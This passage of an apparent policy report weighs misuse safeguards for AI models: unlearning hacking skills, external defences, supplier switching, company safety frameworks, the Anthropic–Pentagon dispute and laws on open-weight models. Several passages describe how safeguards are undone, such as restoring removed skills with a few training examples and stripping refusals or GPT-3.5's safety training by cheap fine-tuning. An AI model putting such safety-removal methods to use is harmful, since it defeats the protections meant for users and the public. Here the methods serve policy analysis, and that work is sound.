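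Removing the model's ability in Perl caused a different problem. With a method that edited the whole model, the share of Perl problems the model could solve fell slowly at first, then dropped from 46% to 11% within six training steps, which left little chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much of its ability in Bash, another programming language, before it had lost enough Perl. Setting the method to protect Bash didn't help, and the model still lost too much Bash first in all five of the next runs.

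Editing a single layer of the model did less damage to other skills, but in every case a handful of training examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Bengio and colleagues likewise describe research in which brief retraining reversed this kind of removal. The effect of a small edit can also shrink before anyone attacks it, because developers usually store released weights with less numerical precision than they use in training, and rounding erases the smallest changes. In early runs, the effect was between two and seven times smaller in the saved copies than during training. A developer should therefore test the exact file it plans to release.

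Larger models might behave differently, and a failure to remove Perl doesn't prove that knowledge about weapons can't be removed. Perl may be an unusually hard case because it has so much in common with other programming languages, but hacking has the same difficulty. Proud and Fram conclude that developers can't yet rely on these methods alone to show that an open-weight model is safe. They also write that open-weight models haven't reached the level at which removing skills from the weights becomes critical. That may be true of biological weapons, but AISI's results make it harder to believe about hacking.

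### Legitimate users and the argument from context

Removing a skill from a model also takes it away from people who would have used it well. The test that O'Brien and colleagues used includes a question about which viruses carry genes into cells most efficiently. Researchers who develop gene therapies also need to know the answer. Hacking skills have good uses too. Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open-weight models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. A hospital that checks its systems with K3.1 Pro would probably miss some flaws that the version with its hacking skills intact would have found.

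The harm may even fall mainly on legitimate users. An attacker who notices that a model is bad at hacking can look for a better one, while the hospital's staff may be allowed to use only the model their employer has approved. They may also never notice what it misses, whereas if it refused, they would at least know it was withholding something.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue more generally in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful depends mostly on who uses it and for what, and that the model usually lacks that information. Their main example is a phishing email, which may only ask someone to open a document before a deadline, as many genuine emails do. The malicious part is the linked page or file, which the model writing the email never receives. A developer could prevent its model from writing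 such emails only by preventing it from writing ordinary ones too.

They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. Against phishing, these include the scanners that email providers run and the warnings that browsers show before opening a dangerous site. Unlike safety configurations, these defences work the same way whichever model the criminal used, so switching models does not help him reach the victim's inbox.

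The phishing example is convincing, but it doesn't apply equally well to every harm. A few outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in practically any context, so a developer loses nothing of value by making its model unable to produce them. Some harms also have no equivalent of a spam filter. A school can't install software that detects whether a pupil has learned any algebra, and a woman may find out about a deepfake only after her colleagues have seen it. Where a single successful attempt could kill many people, relying on catching every attempt afterwards would be reckless.

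The results on filtered training data are another reason to doubt the strongest version of the argument. A model that never learned a body of specialised knowledge is less useful to a weapon-maker in any product, even an unmonitored one, so in that sense some of its safety does belong to the model. But the same experiments also support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the filtered models could answer once the information was in the prompt. The danger of such a model therefore depends partly on the documents and search tools that a user connects to it.

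Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people having different harms in mind. A developer can do little in the model's weights to prevent misuse of a skill like writing emails, which is useful to millions of people and harmful only because of what a few do with it. Specialised knowledge that few people legitimately need can be left out with much less loss to users. Hacking is the most difficult case because many people need the skill for defence and attackers can do great damage with it.

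O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could reduce the conflict by leaving the dangerous knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a separate database. The model could consult the database only for users the provider trusts. A vaccine researcher would get full answers and an anonymous user would not, even though both used the same weights. This makes the weakness of filtering useful, but only if the provider controls access to the database. With an open-weight model, users can attach any documents they like.

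### Another developer's weights

A safeguard built into a model's weights still works when the user switches to another product that runs the same model. If the user switches to another developer's model, the weights are different, so the first safeguard's resistance to tampering no longer matters.

Moonshot's test shows how switching reduces the value of its cuts. A hacker who can use any open-weight model will choose the best one available, so only the highest score matters. Assuming the two models in the table were the best available, the cuts lowered the highest score from 90.5% to 85.7%, the score of DeepSeek's model. That is a drop of 4.8 points, although Moonshot's own model lost 9.5. If DeepSeek's model had scored 91%, the cuts would not have lowered the highest score at all.

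By the same calculation, a developer's restraint is worth most when its model has a high marginal risk, the term researchers use for the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with the alternatives. A company whose model is far ahead of the rest can keep a skill out of everyone's reach until a competitor catches up. If the company is in the middle of the field, withholding the skill mostly protects people who weren't going to look for another model anyway.

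One developer's safeguards might occasionally limit another developer's model indirectly. In the government tests, Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks that involved taking control of Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the best comparison models solved 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. The American government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain few examples of the skill. If this is what happened, the filters kept the skill out of Moonshot's models, at least for a while. About three months later, a version of Moonshot's next model solved 90.5% of the tasks on the company's own hacking test.

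## Can company policies and laws reach the alternatives?

Moonshot's data cuts achieved about half as much as they first seemed to because a rival's model was nearly as good at hacking. Any company considering restricting a use faces the same problem, and the usual excuse for not doing so is "if we refuse, others will supply it". That is often true when one company acts alone, but not once the main suppliers all restrict the same use, which companies have found hard to arrange among themselves. Laws can bind many suppliers at once, though they reach large developers and online services much better than models people have already downloaded.

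### Three suppliers and one restriction

In an invented example, three equally good chatbots each handle 400 harmful requests of a certain kind a month. If one or two chatbots restrict these requests, 90% of the affected requests move to a chatbot that still allows them. If all three restrict them, 30% move to the only remaining alternative, an open-weight model that takes some effort to install. Requests that move do as much harm as before, nobody evades the restrictions, and no harmless users leave.

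| Chatbots that restrict | Uses affected | Uses that move | Uses that stop | Fall in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 400 | 360 | 40 | 3% |
| Two | 800 | 720 | 80 | 7% |
| Three | 1,200 | 360 | 840 | 70% |

Now suppose that each company cares about all the harm, whichever chatbot causes it, but that restricting its own chatbot costs it as much as preventing 100 harmful uses is worth. The first company to restrict would prevent only 40 uses and the second another 40, so neither would find it worth the cost. All three companies can reason correctly and still not restrict, although together they could have prevented 840 harmful uses at a combined cost equivalent to 300.

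Once the other two companies have restricted, the third would prevent another 760 uses by joining them, so it should. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company would restrict if it were sure the others would too, and credible promises can solve it. But the last company to hold out also keeps the 720 uses that left its rivals. If it values that business enough, it will hold out whatever the others do. Promises then achieve little, and the companies need an enforced rule.

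Restricting first can also be worthwhile for a company if its rivals may follow. In the example, a company that restricts alone loses the equivalent of 60 uses, but it gains 740 if both rivals follow. Going first therefore pays off on average if the chance that both will follow is more than 7.5%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar case for what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing this a few times. This is his own account of his company's influence. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy is a firmer example. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months.

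### What companies promise about their rivals

AI companies' safety policies, usually called safety frameworks, set out which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a certain level of ability. Some also cover what happens if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model capable of severe harm without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework covers only extreme harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the clause gives OpenAI no reason to relax its rules on, say, sexual roleplay with teenagers.

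Under the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they judge whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless rival could therefore influence that judgement without OpenAI having to invoke the clause and meet its conditions.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. It used to commit the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, though a footnote allowed exceptions. In 2023 these covered only an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards.

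In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this by arguing that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards.

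Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The version in force since July 2026 covers these cases for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. These promises make sense in an assurance game, but neither applies if Anthropic has a careless close competitor, which is the case people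 worry about most.

The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and the company has since done something similar. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It is too early to tell whether rivals will follow or just take its customers.

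Other large developers also compare their models with what is already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, referred to this kind of comparison. The other four are listed below as they stood then.

| Company | How other models count |
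|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | It may adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | It asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a particular threat |
| Microsoft | It considers what a model adds to other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It asks whether a model gives material help beyond other public research and tools, which might include rival models |

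In an earlier version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind said that following its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025.

A joint agreement could give companies the assurance they lack. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

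Companies that want to go further may also worry about competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the legal risk may deter American AI companies from cooperating on safety even when the benefits are clear.

### Should a company judge its model against its rivals' models?

Marginal risk is a reasonable concern. If anyone can download a model that gives the same help with a cyberattack, a company that refuses the request may stop hardly any attackers while inconveniencing honest security researchers. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than a model's total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data. Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine new open-weight models. They would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for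 releases that exceed the best closed models, and use lighter checks for those well below them.

To apply the idea to rivals, though, a company has to know what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. It may not know this even about its own model. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them. Information about a rival is harder to get, and some safeguards aren't visible from outside. A company under commercial pressure could easily overestimate how dangerous a competitor's model is.

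Williams and colleagues also point out that some risks grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. A chatbot that responds badly to suicidal users harms its own users, most of whom might never have tried a rival. The argument that people could get the same responses elsewhere is weakest here, because these users weren't looking for harmful ones. It is stronger for deliberate misuse, but even then an attacker may get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone.

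The comparison can also weaken standards gradually. If each new model may be 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, ten such small steps raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the careless rival prevents it from adding to the risk in exactly this way, but still lets the least careful developer determine how far everyone else can weaken their safeguards.

One remedy is to measure risk against a fixed point in the past. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline that excludes modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. OpenAI uses both kinds. It decides whether a model is dangerous in biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline, but the rival clause lets the safeguards for that model depend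 on what competitors have done since.

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more people. The comparison is fair for harms to a chatbot's own users but less so for misuse. An airline's careful maintenance protects its passengers whatever other airlines do, while a chatbot's refusal protects nobody if the attacker gets identical help elsewhere.

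### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Customers can also leave a supplier because of its rules. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work.

The department had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal early in 2026. OpenAI accepted use for any lawful purpose, but said its agreement also reflected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two companies therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about who would decide what the limits meant in practice, and less about their aims.

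Anthropic has won one court ruling and lost another. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the ruling still stood.

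The case shows how a supplier's limits can fail when rivals offer easier terms. If every leading supplier had insisted on the same two limits in the same words, the department would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or run an open-weight one. The appeals court's reasoning also makes limits harder to keep. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier needs some continuing control over a model to filter or monitor its use, so customers who share the government's view have a reason to prefer models whose developers lack that control.

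### Where the law can act

A law can impose the same duty on every supplier in a market, so a company that restricts a use no longer has to rely on its rivals to do the same voluntarily. How much switching this prevents depends on who in the supply chain has the duty.

| Where the law acts | Example | Switching it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | EU AI Act | Moving to another large developer's model | Smaller models and altered copies |
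| Online services | UK Online Safety Act, US state chatbot laws | Moving to another service the law covers | VPNs, services that ignore the law, models on home computers |
| App stores | Age-check laws in Utah and Texas | Installing a rival's app under a false age | Websites and models on home computers |
| Hosting sites | EU Product Liability Directive | Finding an altered model ready to download | Non-commercial sharing and files people already have |
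| Release of new models | Bills before the US Congress | Moving to a new model that a regulator has blocked | Models already released, and probably many foreign ones |

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models above that threshold must assess and reduce the risks, so a user who switches between two such models should find some protection in each.

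Those duties may not apply when a user moves to a small open-weight model or downloads a safety-removed copy of a large one. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, and under the European Commission's guidelines minor adjustments don't count. Removing a model's refusals can take a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, so one of the most dangerous changes a person can make is too small to trigger a developer's duties.

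Legal duties may still improve what the big companies promise. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian law and the EU's code of practice, OpenAI makes a commitment based on the model's own risk. It says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further protections. However, OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as well, and the EU code leaves some room for comparisons with other models too. Williams and colleagues say the code appears to let developers compare their security with that of open models, but they find it less clear whether developers may do the same for other safety measures.

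Laws aimed at services apply closer to the point of use. Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites with British users to check that visitors are adults. VPN use in Britain jumped when the checks began in July 2025. Under similar American laws, more than half of the viewing time on restricted sites continued, mainly through VPNs, and some viewing moved to sites that ignored the laws. A regulator can pursue sites that don't comply, but it can do much less about VPNs. A company could close that route on its own service by checking every user's age, wherever they are.

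Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science counted almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 US states in 2026 (JCOTS, *AI Chatbots*, 2026). Sixteen states had passed laws by the end of July, and ten of the bills that passed had specific provisions for minors.

Many of these bills target "companion" chatbots, which companies market for friendship or romance. If a law covers only these, a teenager can switch to a general chatbot and have much the same conversation. The commission sees no meaningful difference, for policy purposes, between companion chatbots and general chatbots that people use for company. How well these laws work also depends on how strict the age check is, since "age assurance" covers anything from typing in a date of birth to uploading a driving licence.

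Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check users' ages, and the Texas law has faced a court challenge. The approach suits chatbots well because a fifteen-year-old who leaves ChatGPT for another company's app now gets another chance to lie about his age, whereas a store that has his age on record can pass it on to every app he installs. He could still open the same chatbot in a web browser.

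Hosting sites are the last point where anyone can intervene before an altered model reaches a home computer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. Gomes argues that companies distributing open-weight models commercially could therefore be liable for harm from missing or defective safeguards. The directive exempts free and open-source software shared outside a commercial activity, which probably covers many of the volunteers who make safety-removed models. A duty on every large hosting site would have hindered the archivists who moved Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face, but they would still have had the copies on their own drives.

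Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced models, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

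Approval before release is the most interesting of these ideas for switching, because it could stop a dangerous open-weight model before it is copied. It would not affect models already released, and Americans could still download weights published by developers in other countries. Amodei's outline for legislation also includes testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. If the other leading companies had to follow the same rules, Anthropic would face less of the competitive disadvantage it gave as a reason for dropping its pause commitment.

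### Does restricting open models drive their users out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restrictions on open-weight models can undermine safety. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can audit what they do. If governments also offer a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service, he expects more of the use to stay where auditors can see it. He prefers letting models circulate widely and building the checks into the chips that run them.

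The evidence he gives for the first prediction is real, but it mostly concerns other things. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The case shows that some buyers evaded export controls, but not how many others the controls stopped, and it involves hardware rather than models. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, but people were free to publish them throughout that growth, so restrictions can hardly have caused it. He also cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff used prohibited AI tools. Like other surveys of shadow AI, it provides little evidence of how much use moved because of a ban.

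None of this measures a displacement rate, and Gomes doesn't estimate relative harm, which he would have to do to show that a restriction backfires. Use that moves out of sight is harder to study and police, but it isn't necessarily more harmful. Gomes accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and claims only that displacement may offset the gain. That claim is plausible, but his title and conclusion are stronger than his evidence supports.

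He gives no data for the prediction that a supervised alternative retains more use, but evidence from elsewhere partly supports it. Britain's larger blocks on pirate sites pushed some users towards paid legal streaming, which blocking a single site had not done. This suggests that restrictions and legal alternatives work best together, since people seem to choose the legal option when the illegal ones become troublesome enough. At work, approved AI accounts have spread very quickly, but the share of European staff with personal accounts has barely changed.

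The hardware proposal also has gaps. Gomes would start by requiring chips to keep a signed record of large training runs, tying the most capable models to approved machines, and making the hardware check in regularly. The threshold for recording would be well below the scale of today's leading models, but removing refusals takes so little computing power that it could fall below almost any threshold. He makes the same objection to the EU's rules. Existing chips would also remain in use for years, and a small model on an ordinary laptop wouldn't need a governed chip. He acknowledges the danger that governments could use such controls for surveillance or to shut down computing they dislike.

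### The case for holding back open weights

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress that a release of open weights can't be reversed, which is the strongest reason to restrict it. Licence terms offer little protection, since people who intend to misuse a model can ignore them. They also aren't reassured that no catastrophe has happened so far, because developers might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after thousands of people had downloaded it.

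They also describe the worst form of the three-supplier problem, in which one company may decide that a model is too dangerous to release openly, and another can publish an equivalent with hardly any testing. The second company can't withdraw the model later, as it could with a hosted chatbot.

Holding back the strongest open models would also make other developers' restrictions on closed models more effective. In the invented example, restricting all three chatbots reduced harm by 70% because the remaining alternative was inconvenient. The reduction would be larger if that alternative were also much weaker, since each displaced use would do less harm. But if it were as good as the chatbots and as easy to use, restricting them might achieve very little.

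Gomes has two good replies. The first is that closed models aren't safe from retraining either. He cites an experiment in which researchers undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's retraining service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. This is a serious weakness, but OpenAI can fix it by checking what customers submit or withdrawing the service, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can do neither.

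His second reply is harder to answer. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. For many governments and universities elsewhere, a downloaded model is the only advanced AI they can run and adapt without sending their data abroad. A broad ban would harm them greatly, and would still fail if developers in one major country kept publishing models.

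Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how dangerous it is and on evidence that its developer can control the risks. They don't propose a broad ban, and under a rule like this most of the small models that a ministry or university can run on its own servers would probably remain available. The dispute would then mainly be about the few models strong enough to give attackers something they can't already get, and about whether the countries whose companies build those models would all agree to withhold them.
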